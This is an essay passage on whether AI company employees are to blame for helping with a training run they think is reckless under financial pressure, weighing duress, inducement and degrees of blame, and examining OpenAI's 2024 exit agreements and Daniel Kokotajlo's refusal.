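Al and colleagues distinguish three worries called undue inducement. A large payment might make people underestimate the risks. It might lead people who should not take part to hide their medical history. Or it might be so hard to resist that people enrol against their own wishes, even though they understand the risks.

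Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested the worry about risk with real patients, using two existing clinical trials. They randomly assigned 654 people to an offer of $0, $200 or $500 for joining a trial that compared ways to stop smoking, and 642 people to an offer of $0, $100 or $300 for joining a trial that tried to get hospital patients to walk more.

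In the smoking trial, 21.8 per cent of patients agreed to join without payment, 35.9 per cent for $200 and 47.1 per cent for $500. In the walking trial the money made no significant difference, with 45.4, 48.1 and 43.0 per cent agreeing. Halpern and colleagues also asked patients to rate the risk on a ten-point scale. If money dulled people's sense of danger, higher payments should have weakened the link between seeing a risk and staying out. An odds ratio above 1 would have pointed towards this kind of undue inducement, and the upper ends of the confidence intervals were only 1.15 and 0.99. Patients who were offered more also did not spend less time on the risk sections of the consent form, understand the trial less well or feel more coerced.

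These results are good evidence about payments of a few hundred dollars. Halpern told The Hospitalist that they should settle concerns about moderate payments in low-risk trials. According to MDedge, his team relied on patients' own ratings of risk and could not measure whether those who declined had felt coerced. An accompanying commentary objected that bioethicists do not agree on what undue inducement is, and that the team had tested its own interpretation. Halpern replied, according to MDedge, that some data were better than conjecture. The researcher's grant is 8,000 times the largest payment in these trials. She is also judging a risk to strangers, whereas the patients were judging risks to themselves.

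Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, studied how people inform themselves once they know what they stand to earn, which is closer to her situation. He offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects such as mealworms and mole crickets. Before deciding, some of them could choose between a video on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not. The share who chose the encouraging video rose from 81.2 per cent at $3 to 88.7 per cent at $30. The higher payment raised the share who agreed to eat the insects by 33 percentage points among students who could choose a video and by 23 points among those who could not, although the difference between these two increases could have been due to chance.

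Ambuehl then let the students see, touch and smell the insects and asked for the lowest sum they would now accept. About a fifth of the choices at $3 were mistakes, meaning that the student now wanted more than the promised payment, compared with just under a tenth at $30. In a second experiment, with 406 people, he offered between €20 and €80 to take a chance of losing €100. Those who could earn more preferred an adviser who tended to recommend taking the risk, but their decisions did not become noticeably worse. Ambuehl also shows mathematically that a perfectly rational person would slant her search for information in this way. The more she stands to earn, the less she loses by accepting wrongly and the more she loses by refusing wrongly, so she benefits from consulting the source less likely to talk her out of it.

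This reasoning fails when someone else bears the risk. Thirty dollars partly compensates the student for the disgust of eating the cricket, but the researcher's $4 million does not compensate the people the run might harm. If she reads only the reassuring memos because of what she stands to earn, she may be acting sensibly for herself, but she is treating her own pay as compensation for the risk to them. An official who took a bribe and then avoided reading the engineer's report could hardly excuse himself by saying he did not know what was in it.

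Some AI workers probably do have a partial excuse of this kind. Someone who joined a company at 23, among colleagues who all own equity and think the risk is small, may never have had a fair chance to think otherwise. But the excuse applies only to people who do not see the danger. The researcher already thinks the run is reckless, so whatever effect the money had on her, it did not keep her from seeing the danger.

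If the researcher hides her doubts from a safety review to keep her position, she is like the volunteers who conceal their medical history. Al and colleagues report evidence that payment motivates such deception, though they also cite research suggesting that larger payments do not increase it. The volunteers mainly endanger themselves and the quality of the trial. Her silence would be a second wrong, and money would not excuse it any more than it excuses the first.

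Al and colleagues themselves defend the third worry, about offers that people cannot resist. They would limit incentives to about €100, on top of payment for time and expenses, until there is better evidence. They think a decision is not really a person's own if she would feel strongly alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to make it, and they suggest regret and dropout rates as rough measures. They do not extend this argument to jobs, though people often work reluctantly for money, because they think consent to research needs stricter protection, partly to preserve people's control over their own bodies, which paying a researcher to train a model does not threaten.

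### Accepting the terms in advance

The researcher knew about the vesting schedule when she signed, and the Model Penal Code denies the duress defence to people who recklessly put themselves where such pressure was likely. Under the Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who got into the situation negligently loses the defence only for crimes that can be committed negligently.

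Two English cases from 1987 show that the rule depends on whether the defendant took the risk of violence by joining the group. In *R v Sharp*, the defendant had joined a gang that robbed post offices with guns. He said that the leader had threatened to shoot him when he tried to pull out. The Court of Appeal refused him the defence of duress because he had joined knowing what kind of gang it was. In *R v Shepherd*, the defendant had joined a group of shoplifters, who threatened him and his family with violence when he wanted to stop. The court quashed his conviction because the jury should have decided whether he had taken that risk by joining people who only stole from shops.

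The reason for the rule may still apply to the researcher because she put herself under pressure, even though nobody threatened her with a gun and working at an AI company is not a crime. She could object that she accepted the vesting schedule in an agreement with the company. The people whom the run endangers were not party to that agreement, so it should not weaken her excuse towards them. But we sometimes trace blame back to an earlier choice. We blame a drunk driver who cannot stop in time because he could easily have avoided drinking before he drove. Similarly, the researcher could have refused the grant without penalty on the day she signed, or asked for more salary and less equity.

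Tracing can make her answerable only for what she could have foreseen at the time. She loses an excuse this way only if, when she joined, she foresaw both that leaving would be expensive and that the company would probably ask her to do something wrong. Almost everyone who takes equity foresees that leaving will be expensive. Someone who joined already convinced that the company's work was reckless foresaw both, and is like Sharp. Someone who joined to work on making models safer, and had good reason to think the company would let her, may have taken no unjustifiable risk.

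### Surprises after signing

A worker may say that her equity grew more than she expected. This answers the charge that she knowingly accepted so much pressure, although people take equity partly because it may grow. But while the rise makes leaving more expensive, it also makes leaving easier to afford. If the price has tripled by month 24, she has $6 million in vested units instead of the $2 million she expected. The reply works better for a worker who has not reached the cliff, since she forfeits three times as much as she expected and keeps nothing, or for one who cannot sell her vested shares, though even for them an unexpected chance to become rich is not a hardship.

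Suppose instead that the researcher joined a careful company, and eighteen months later its managers cut the time for testing and scheduled the run. Like Shepherd, she did not accept the risk, because she had no reason to expect it, so her signature does not count against her. But Shepherd could ask a jury to consider his defence because the gang had threatened his family, and the researcher would still need to show that losing her units was pressure of a kind that excuses. Once she learns of the change, she is also fully informed and has to decide what to do from then on.

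The most complete reply is available to a worker whose employer did not disclose a term when it hired her, because she could not have accepted a term she had not heard of. Some OpenAI staff said this had happened with the conditions attached to their vested equity when they left. If the term was in a long equity document that she signed without reading closely, she was careless, but few people would call her reckless. The reply covers only the undisclosed term, however. A hidden condition on what she could say after leaving may help to excuse her silence, but it would not excuse her work on the training run, because she knew what would happen to her unvested units.

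### Staying for the next vesting date

After the cliff, the researcher's units vest every month. The agreement she signed sets out what the company will give her if she stays, but it does not oblige her to stay. She is therefore free to reconsider each month whether to stay for the next $83,000, and if she stays, she is not merely keeping her side of the agreement.

She cannot claim the pressure of the whole unvested sum while taking responsibility for only one month of work. If at month 24 she decides to stay only until the next vesting date, she stays for $83,000 in units at the original price, and not many people would accept that as an excuse for helping with a dangerous run. If she says that $2 million kept her there, she is counting two more years of vesting, so she has to answer for two years of work, including any runs the company starts in that time.

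In practice people decide to take a job and then go to work, and somebody who reconsidered every month would find it hard to do anything well. This is a reasonable defence of a worker who has no doubts about what she is doing, but a poor one for the researcher, who has concluded that the run is reckless and so has a reason to reconsider, whether or not a vesting date is near. Her reasons for delay also get weaker with each date she lets pass, because she has more savings and has had more time to find another job.

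The two months before a vesting cliff are the main exception, because most of what she gains by waiting is pay for work she has already done. Many people would understand her waiting, especially if she could spend the time on something other than the run. After the cliff she no longer has that reason to stay, but the company may give her another. Technology companies often give employees further equity grants, so a worker who stays always has something unvested. If the researcher accepts another grant after deciding that the run is reckless, she can no longer say she learned the facts too late, because she knew them when she signed.

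## The view that constrained workers stay answerable but deserve less blame

Suppose a man on the researcher's team has no savings and pays his mother's nursing-home fees out of his salary. Like the researcher, he thinks the training run is reckless but does his part anyway. He could probably find another job within a few months, so he is not under duress as most philosophers understand it. Still, few people would blame him as much as a colleague who stayed for the second half of a $4 million grant. If every case must be classified as either duress or inducement, both of theirs count as inducement.

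People who hold this view usually argue that someone who gives in to pressure is normally still responsible for what she does, even if whoever pressured her wronged her. But they think she deserves less blame the harder it was for her to refuse, and more blame the greater the harm she helped to do.

### Giving in because it is sensible

If a mugger threatens to beat you up and you hand over your wallet, you have probably made the sensible choice. Harry Frankfurt argued in "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973) that you are also responsible for it. As the teaching handout *Coercion* explains, he thought that a person who submits because that seems most reasonable has made her own decision, however unpleasant. The exception, for offers as well as threats, is a person driven by a motive she cannot resist and does not want. An example is a man with a pathological terror of bee stings who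 does as he is told to avoid one, though he may see that accepting the sting would be more reasonable.

Most AI workers who stay are more like the mugger's victim than like the man who fears bees. A visa holder who spends a week weighing her family's home against her part in the training run, and decides to stay, has made up her own mind. She is responsible for that choice, but not necessarily to blame for it. Nobody criticises the mugger's victim for handing over his wallet, since he is the one who loses by it. The visa holder has more to answer for because her choice puts other people at risk.

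Frankfurt did not think a worker's responsibility depends on who created the pressure on her, so on his view it makes no difference whether she stays because of her manager's ultimatum or because of immigration rules.

The worker's dependence may affect how we judge her manager. According to the handout, Frankfurt held that refusing somebody a benefit can amount to a threat if she depends on you for it, needs it to avoid a serious decline in her welfare, and can get it only on unfair terms, such as doing something wrong. A manager who knows that no other employer will sponsor her visa, and who will keep her on only if she works on a reckless run, meets all three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out that this analysis seems to drop out of the later and more influential part of Frankfurt's essay, which concerns the victim's will. The manager can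 therefore have threatened her even though she remains responsible for what she did.

### Blaming the employer does not clear the worker

White's *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (2017) criticises Frankfurt for locating the wrong of coercion in the victim's psychology. A boss may threaten to fire an employee who hands in his reports late, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres. The employee might find the threat to his tyres much easier to resist, so the moral difference cannot lie in how hard a threat is to resist. Victims also don't usually wish they had a different motive. Someone who gives a mugger her money wholeheartedly wants to live, and a visa holder who stays for her son's sake is usually glad that she cares about him.

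White's own explanation is that a coercive threat shifts a responsibility onto someone who should not have to bear it. Each of us is responsible for making sure we behave permissibly. A mugger who threatens to shoot you unless you pay has stopped doing this herself and left it to you, because whether she shoots now depends on your choice. She wrongs you even if she never fires. But you do acquire a real responsibility. If she threatens to shoot a bystander instead and you refuse to pay, people may fairly accuse you of callousness when the bystander dies. The mugger is still mainly to blame, and she has given up none of her own responsibility.

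On this account, blaming the company more does not require blaming the worker less. Suppose the manager says that if the researcher leaves, the company will start the run without the safety tests she was going to do. He is threatening strangers to influence her, much as the mugger threatens the bystander, and she now has to consider what will happen to them if she goes. That may be a good reason to stay and do the tests, but it would not justify helping to make the run larger. White distinguishes threats from warnings, so a colleague who only predicts that the managers will drop the tests does not wrong her, although he gives her the same reason to stay.

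Bagnoli (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in *Claiming Responsibility for Action Under Duress* by comparing threats with physical force. A man who pushes your hand onto a lever does not need you to decide anything, but a man who threatens you needs you to consider the threat and choose to comply. Bagnoli argues that the man who threatens you wrongs you in the exercise of your ability to deliberate, and that you remain responsible for what you do because you did deliberate. She adds that your responsibility makes his wrong no less serious or visible. People sometimes hesitate to criticise AI workers because they think doing so excuses executives. If Bagnoli is right, they can blame the executives fully and still ask the staff to explain themselves.

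The fact that staff deliberated does not settle how much blame they deserve. Someone who does wrong to save her family and someone who does the same wrong to keep her parking space have both deliberated, but the first deserves less blame.

### Why blame can fall by degrees

Nelkin's (2016) *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* starts from the everyday assumption that people can be more or less to blame, and connects the degree of blame with how difficult it was to act well. If two people each fail to return a lost purse, we blame the one who only had to return it to a neighbour more than the one who would have had to walk ten miles through snow.

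Acting well can be difficult because it takes effort or because it takes sacrifice. Resigning takes hardly any effort, so it is difficult for the researcher because of what she would lose. It seems fairer to measure that loss by what it would do to her life and to the people who rely on her. We should not measure it by how much she minds, because a greedy person finds it harder to give up $2 million than a generous one does, and the greediest workers would then have the best excuse.

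Brink and Nelkin's *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013) gives a more general account, on which it is fair to blame someone only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. She must have been able to recognise what is wrong and to act on that judgement, and her situation must have been reasonably free of threats and hard choices. A man who drives a getaway car because robbers have threatened his wife can tell right from wrong, but his situation gives him little chance to act on it. Abilities and situations both vary by degree, so Brink and Nelkin conclude that responsibility does too. Brink's *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility* (2021) develops the account, applies it to topics including injustice, addiction and war, and argues for taking partial excuses seriously.

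Most AI workers know right from wrong and can control themselves, so they differ mainly in their situations. Brink and Nelkin, however, suggest that adolescents resist peer pressure less well than adults, which would make the same pressure a better excuse for them. This may also be true, to a small degree, of a 22-year-old in his first job among older colleagues he admires.

Some people would accept that we go easier on workers in hard situations but deny that those workers are less to blame. Corrado leaves room for this view in the San Diego Law Review, writing that the worse a person's alternatives, the less responsible she is, "or at least the less inclined we are to punish" her. Brink and Nelkin want courts to keep mercy separate from reduced blame. In their view, a judge may choose whether to reduce a sentence out of mercy, but whether the defendant had a fair chance to avoid the crime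 should not be left to the judge's discretion.

Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's principle cannot explain why it matters whether people know they are doing wrong. Suppose two engineers with equal abilities and savings work on the run, and only one realises that it is reckless. They had the same opportunity to refuse, but many of us would blame the one who knew more. If Husak is right, blame depends on more than what a worker would lose by refusing, and comparing workers' losses has to assume that they knew equally well what they were doing.

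### Weighing the cost against the harm

Brink and Nelkin also think a person may have a full or partial excuse when she does harm to avoid a substantial but smaller harm to herself, because the pressure was more than she could or should be expected to resist. This suggests that the more harm someone does, the more she must have stood to lose for the pressure to excuse her.

Suppose an engineer at a car company will be fired unless she obeys her manager. Most people would forgive her for backdating an invoice on his orders, but not for certifying brakes that she knows will fail, although she would lose her job for refusing either order. They would forgive her for the brakes only if she had faced something like a threat to her life.

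The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case in *Against Utilitarianism* that helps show which losses count for most. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work, partly because of his poor health. His wife has to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the older chemist says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal.

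Hardly anyone would judge George as harshly as a healthy chemist who takes the same job because it pays better than three others. The inducement view seems wrong, then, to give George no more excuse than the other man. It does so because George has received only an offer and will be no worse off than before if he turns it down. But both men received the same offer, so the difference in blame must come from what happens to each of them if he declines.

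George's children would also bear much of the loss if he refused, and they have not chosen to make a sacrifice for his principles. If he were single, he could decide that his principles were worth a few years of poverty, and we might admire him for it. But he has duties to his children that he doesn't have to himself. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) illustrates the kind of commitment Williams had in mind with a father who is committed to looking after his own son, not children in general, and who wants no part in other people's schemes to hurt someone. George has to break one of these commitments whichever way he decides. A worker who would lose only her own money does not face this conflict.

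This is a reason to give more weight to losses that fall on dependants, but only if the losses are serious. Moving from a private school to a decent public one is a disappointment, and a worker with $3.5 million in unvested units can't claim it as a hardship. The people whom the weapons may kill have children too. It is also disputed how much a parent may favour his own family. Brink and Nelkin consider a man who kills an innocent person because someone has threatened to rape a person he loves. Murder is the greater evil, so he seems to have at most an excuse. They add that this is less clear if morality permits people to give extra weight to their own concerns and relationships. The more weight it permits, the more often a parent like George will be justified and so not need an excuse.

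The older chemist's remark about a more zealous replacement is a different kind of argument because, if it is sound, George does some good by taking the job, whatever his family's needs. Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, would find it obvious that George should take the job. He objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If Williams is right, a worker cannot clear herself just by pointing out that somebody else would have done her part of the run.

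### Three workers on one task

Suppose Laura, Tom and Elena all prepare data for the same training run. They agree that the run is reckless, and suppose also that it is wrong for each of them to help. Their manager has told each of them to do the work or leave, and if any of them refused, someone equally good would take over within two weeks.

Laura has been at the company for years. She has sold $9 million of vested shares in tender offers and would forfeit another $2 million by leaving. Tom joined three months ago. He has $4 million in unvested units and owes $250,000, mostly for his late father's hospital bills. He could find a job at half his salary within a few months and pay off the debt slowly. Elena has a small grant and a work visa. Her son was two when the family arrived and is now ten, and her husband's right to work depends on her job. She has asked every employer she can think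 of, and none will sponsor her in time, so if she refuses, the family will have to leave the country.

| | Duress | Only an inducement | Blame by degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | No excuse | No excuse | Little or no reduction |
| Tom | No excuse, because he has an acceptable alternative | No excuse | Somewhat less blame, because of the debt |
| Elena | Full excuse, if the ultimatum was wrongful or bad circumstances are enough | No excuse on a strict version | Much less blame |

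Laura's case is easy on any of the views. Frankfurt imagined a robbery victim wearing magic boots that can carry him away instantly. The robber's demand is then at most an ineffective threat, because the victim can leave. Laura is in much the same position because her $9 million lets her leave.

Tom's debt reduces his blame, not the fact that he forfeits twice as much as Laura. If somebody paid off the debt tomorrow, he would be almost as much to blame as she is, because he would have a good job and no money worries. Brink and Nelkin excuse people who lack a fair opportunity through no fault of their own, so the debt would reduce his blame less if he had borrowed to buy a sailing boat, counting on his equity.

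The verdicts on Elena differ most. Somebody who compares refusing with her life before the job could say that she would only be going back to where she started. But that was eight years ago, and her son can hardly remember the place. People who think that pay is only an inducement can accept that she would lose her home without changing their view of pay, because her home is not part of her salary. The difficulty with saying that she acted under duress is that it makes her no more to blame than if she had refused, although she helped with something she knew might hurt people. Most of us would probably think that she deserves some blame, but much less than Laura.

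How much blame each worker deserves should depend on the task, even when the losses from refusing stay the same. Suppose the manager had told all three to help write a press release that slightly exaggerates how thoroughly the company tests its models. Elena would be fully excused and Tom largely excused, while Laura could easily have refused. Now suppose they believe the run has a one in ten chance of killing thousands of people. Tom's debt then excuses almost nothing, and Elena's visa excuses much less than it did.

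Elena's excuse also covers only what she had to do to keep her family in the country. She can't blame her visa if she volunteers for weekend shifts so that the run can start early. She should ask for other work, tell the manager what she thinks is wrong with the run if she can do so safely, and leave when another employer agrees to sponsor her. She owes this to the people the run endangers because she is partly responsible for it.

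### Whether "less blame" is too vague

A critic may object that "less blame" could mean almost anything, and that every worker with a mortgage will claim it. Brink and Nelkin face the same problem in criminal law, where they would give juries a third verdict, guilty but only partially responsible, alongside guilty and not guilty. American law already does something similar in one case, reducing murder to voluntary manslaughter if the victim gave adequate provocation.

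Outside the courts, people can show how much they blame someone by how they respond. Brink and Nelkin mention reproach, public rebuke, keeping one's distance and punishment. A friend might reasonably tell Elena in private that she should have pushed harder for a transfer, but denouncing her by name in a newspaper would be cruel. Laura could hardly complain if someone denounced her that way, or if former colleagues refused to work with her again. Even without a formula, it is clear that Laura deserves more blame than Tom, and Tom more than Elena.

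Some comparisons will stay uncertain, such as between Tom on a very dangerous run and Laura on a slightly dangerous one. But people who ask only whether a worker was under duress have to make the same kind of judgement when they decide whether her alternative was acceptable, and their answer has to be yes or no. On their view, if Tom's debt rose by a few thousand dollars a month, at some point he would go from full blame to none. More plausibly, his blame would fall gradually as the debt grew.

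### Whether catastrophic stakes leave any excuse

The harder objection comes from the rule of proportion. Suppose the researcher thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the run will lead to the deaths of a million people. The expected toll is a thousand deaths, and nobody's salary or home is worth a thousand lives. If harm on this scale outweighs every personal loss, then having more to lose does not reduce blame for the workers who most need an excuse, and Elena would be as much to blame as Laura.

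Elena can have an excuse even though the harm is greater than her loss. If her loss were greater, she would be justified and would not need an excuse. Whether she has one depends on how much we can fairly expect a person to endure, and there is a limit to that, however much is at stake. If a prisoner gives up a military code after days of torture, and thousands of people die as a result, few of us would blame him. But this limit excuses AI workers less than it excuses the prisoner, because people have left their countries, and taken their children with them, for much less than a thousand lives. At these stakes, Elena has a small excuse, but wanting to keep equity is not an excuse for anyone.

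Even a small excuse leaves a difference in blame between Elena and Laura, because "less blame" means less than someone would deserve for doing the same thing freely. If Elena's situation removes a tenth of the blame for helping with a catastrophe, she is still far more to blame than someone who exaggerated in a press release for no reason.

The objection also depends on the worker being sure of her estimate, and many people who worry about advanced AI are not. They may think a disaster unlikely, know that colleagues they respect think it almost impossible, and change their minds from month to month. The less reason someone has to expect a disaster, the less wrong she knowingly does by staying, and the more her own losses can reduce her blame. This applies to a worker who has honestly tried to find out how dangerous the run is and remains unsure, but not to one who tells her friends that the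 company may well kill them all and stays because more of her equity vests in March.

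## OpenAI's exit agreements and whether withholding earned equity is a threat

A worker who resigns before her equity vests mostly loses pay for work she has not yet done, and usually nobody has threatened her. Until May 2024, however, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity that had already vested unless they promised never to criticise the company.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that carried a share of its future profits. The units were valuable, since an employee share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Staff tended to think of vested units like salary already in the bank, which an employer could not take back.

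### What departing workers had to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, had just resigned. Leike at first announced only "I resigned", and people outside the company wondered why those who left explained so little. Piper found that departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested units.

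The condition came from the equity documents that staff accepted when they joined. These required a departing worker to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose her vested units. Few people seem to have thought much about this requirement. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue an employer over anything that happened during the job. The document OpenAI sent to departing staff was called a release, but it also contained the lifelong nondisparagement term and a duty to keep that term secret.

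On 22 May Vox published a second story by the same journalist, this time with the documents. One was a separation letter in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, told the worker that she had to sign within 60 days to keep any vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement itself. In return for her silence, the worker received only the equity she had already earned.

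In two cases that Vox reviewed, workers had only seven days to sign instead of 60. When one worker asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another worker asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) writes in *OpenAI fallout* that the company always extended the deadline when someone held out. But a worker who did not know this had to assume that she had a week to find a lawyer, read a long contract and make a decision that might involve millions of dollars.

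Most people signed. After one person declined the first version and consulted a lawyer, the company no longer told him that it could cancel his units. Instead, it told him that unless he signed he would not be eligible for future tender offers, so he would keep the units but have no practical way to sell them.

OpenAI based these powers on the founding papers of the holding company that handled its equity. Besides the 60-day rule, the papers allowed the company, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. They also let it choose which holders could sell in a tender offer. All three signatures on the last page, dated 10 April 2023, were those of Sam Altman, the chief executive.

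Vox asked four specialists in employment law whether OpenAI's exit terms were normal. One of them, Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". A lawyer who drafts such agreements for a living told Mowshowitz that most of what OpenAI had done was standard practice, and that people who receive equity should expect to sign a nondisparagement term. But the lawyer would not defend the seven-day deadline or the expansion of a release of claims into a lifelong ban on criticism.

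### What OpenAI said and what it changed

OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered that the statement "reflects reality". People close to the company told her that, as they understood it, the policy had changed.

Altman posted an apology on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity, that its exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling it, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon said the provision dated from 2019, his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and the delay was his fault. According to Bloomberg, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May.

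The next day OpenAI told its former employees, in a memo seen by CNBC, that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the nondisparagement terms or the terms against soliciting its staff or customers. A spokesperson added that OpenAI would drop nondisparagement from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

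Within days of the release, Gretchen Krueger, who had resigned on 14 May, criticised the company's failures to take responsibility, and Mowshowitz credits the new policy with leaving her free to do so. But he doubted that the memo bound OpenAI in law, because former employees had given nothing in return for it and it was worded as a statement of intent. He also noted that it did not mention tender offers, or a clause under which OpenAI claimed that it could buy units back at a "fair market value" that it officially put at zero. Asked about the tender offers, the company told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, but this was not a promise to let critics sell.

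How much the executives knew is still disputed. Altman's signature on the holding-company papers does not prove that he had read every clause, since chief executives sign many long documents written by lawyers. Kwon's signature is harder to explain, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. Mowshowitz points out that Lightcap signed such an agreement as late as 29 April 2024, after Kwon's team, by Kwon's own account, had noticed the problem.

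In June 2025, two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, published a report called The OpenAI Files. In it they accuse Altman of approving agreements that he later told the public he had not known about, according to Aqel's *NDAs, Leaks, Lies & More* (2025). The groups drew on media coverage as well as legal documents and insiders' accounts (Nolan, 2025), so their finding may partly repeat what Vox had already shown. In May 2026, Altman testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, where he had to answer claims that he was a habitual liar (Ars Technica, *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial*, 2026). Those claims were about his honesty in general, so they are weak evidence about one clause in the exit agreements.

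What Altman knew hardly matters to the workers' excuse, because someone who had a week to sign faced the same loss whether Altman had asked for the clause or never read it. His knowledge does affect how much he is to blame for the threat.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. He came to think there was a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He told the New York Times that he had urged Sam Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but little had changed. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers.

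He put his vested units at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME gives about $2 million, and he estimated that they made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. If both of his figures are right, the family would have had no more than about $300,000 without them, though he said they were doing fine. He said he was not yet sure what he wanted to say about the company but wanted to keep the ability to criticise it. Giving up the money did not free him to reveal secrets, because he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

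Piper reported in her first story that he had had to surrender the units, but he kept them under the memo of 23 May, in which the company promised not to cancel anyone's units, whether or not they had signed. Mowshowitz also concluded this, and expected OpenAI to let him sell them because of the publicity, though it had not promised to. He was prepared to lose everything when he made his decision, so the outcome does not make it less of a sacrifice. He left in April and his 60 days had not run out by 23 May, so his case does not show what OpenAI would have done if nobody had reported on it.

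Kokotajlo's refusal also exposed the agreements. People who had signed could not mention them, and according to Mowshowitz everyone before him had signed. OpenAI's statement suggests otherwise, since it said the company had never taken vested equity away "even when people didn't sign". If some people had refused and kept their units, OpenAI was less likely to carry out the threat than it seemed. But a worker deciding whether to sign had no way to know this, because hardly anyone who knew the terms could discuss them.

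In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped to organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from current and former employees of AI companies. Under its first principle, companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". Hindering covers more than cancelling equity, and would seem to include excluding a critic from a tender offer. The signatories also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent body, and for a culture in which staff could criticise openly.

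Kokotajlo said in a story carried by the NZ Herald that several current OpenAI employees had endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. This was about two weeks after the company withdrew its exit terms, which suggests that the memo did not reassure everybody, although current employees also had their jobs to think about. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised the group for free, said that whistleblower laws typically protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worries AI workers is legal. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

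In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had required staff to give up their right to government payments for whistleblowers, and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. If the allegations are true, the agreements stopped people from posting criticism online and also discouraged them from privately warning officials who could have acted.

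### Why the demand looks like a threat

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat she has kept in good order, and the landlord says he will return her $2,000 deposit only if she promises never to mention the damp to future tenants. This is a threat on both the predicted and the moral baseline, because she expected to get the money back and it is hers. If he had returned the deposit and promised her another $500 for keeping quiet, that would have been an offer.

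OpenAI's demand was like the landlord's. Suppose the researcher worked there on the grant described at the start, worth $4 million over four years, and resigned at month 24 because of the reckless run. She gave up $2 million in unvested units by leaving. A few days later the company told her she could lose the $2 million that had vested unless she promised never to criticise it. She has a claim only to the vested half, because she had already done the work for it. As Business Insider notes, people who join start-ups accept lower starting salaries in the hope that their equity will be worth a great deal later, so vested equity is partly delayed pay.

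Losing vested units and losing unvested units can look alike in a company's papers. Both kinds lapse under clauses that the worker accepted on joining, and the company can say in either case that it is only applying the rules. If OpenAI had called all its units "unvested until you sign", it could have kept the same power without ever threatening vested equity. But recruits would then have seen that they could work for four years and own nothing, and many would have asked for more salary or a different clause. Someone who had already done the work would also still have a fair claim to be paid for it, whatever the company called the pay.

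The following table sets out what a worker might lose by refusing, in the different forms that have come up so far.

| What she loses | What she refused to do | Had she already done the work? | Did she expect to keep it? | Is it a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested units | Go on working | No | No | No |
| Units not yet past the cliff | Stay until the cliff | Partly | No | Hardly, since she accepted the terms |
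| Extra severance pay | Sign | No | No | No, an offer |
| Vested units | Sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A place in tender offers | Sign | Yes | Yes | Probably, but a less clear case |

Exclusion from tender offers is less clearly a threat, because the worker still owns her units. A private company doesn't have to hold tender offers, and OpenAI's documents let it choose freely who could sell. But OpenAI was holding them, and it said former employees had always been able to take part. A worker excluded for refusing to sign would therefore be worse off than she had reason to expect. This could last a long time, since OpenAI was not about to go public, and she couldn't put the units toward a house until she could sell them. Similarly, the tenant would see little improvement if her landlord agreed that the $2,000 was hers but kept it in his own account for as many years as he liked.

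OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled anyone's equity. But a threat works by making people afraid of what would follow if they refused, and if it works well, nobody has to carry it out. The defence would matter if leavers had known that the company never cancelled equity, but OpenAI had told them in a letter that their units depended on their signature.

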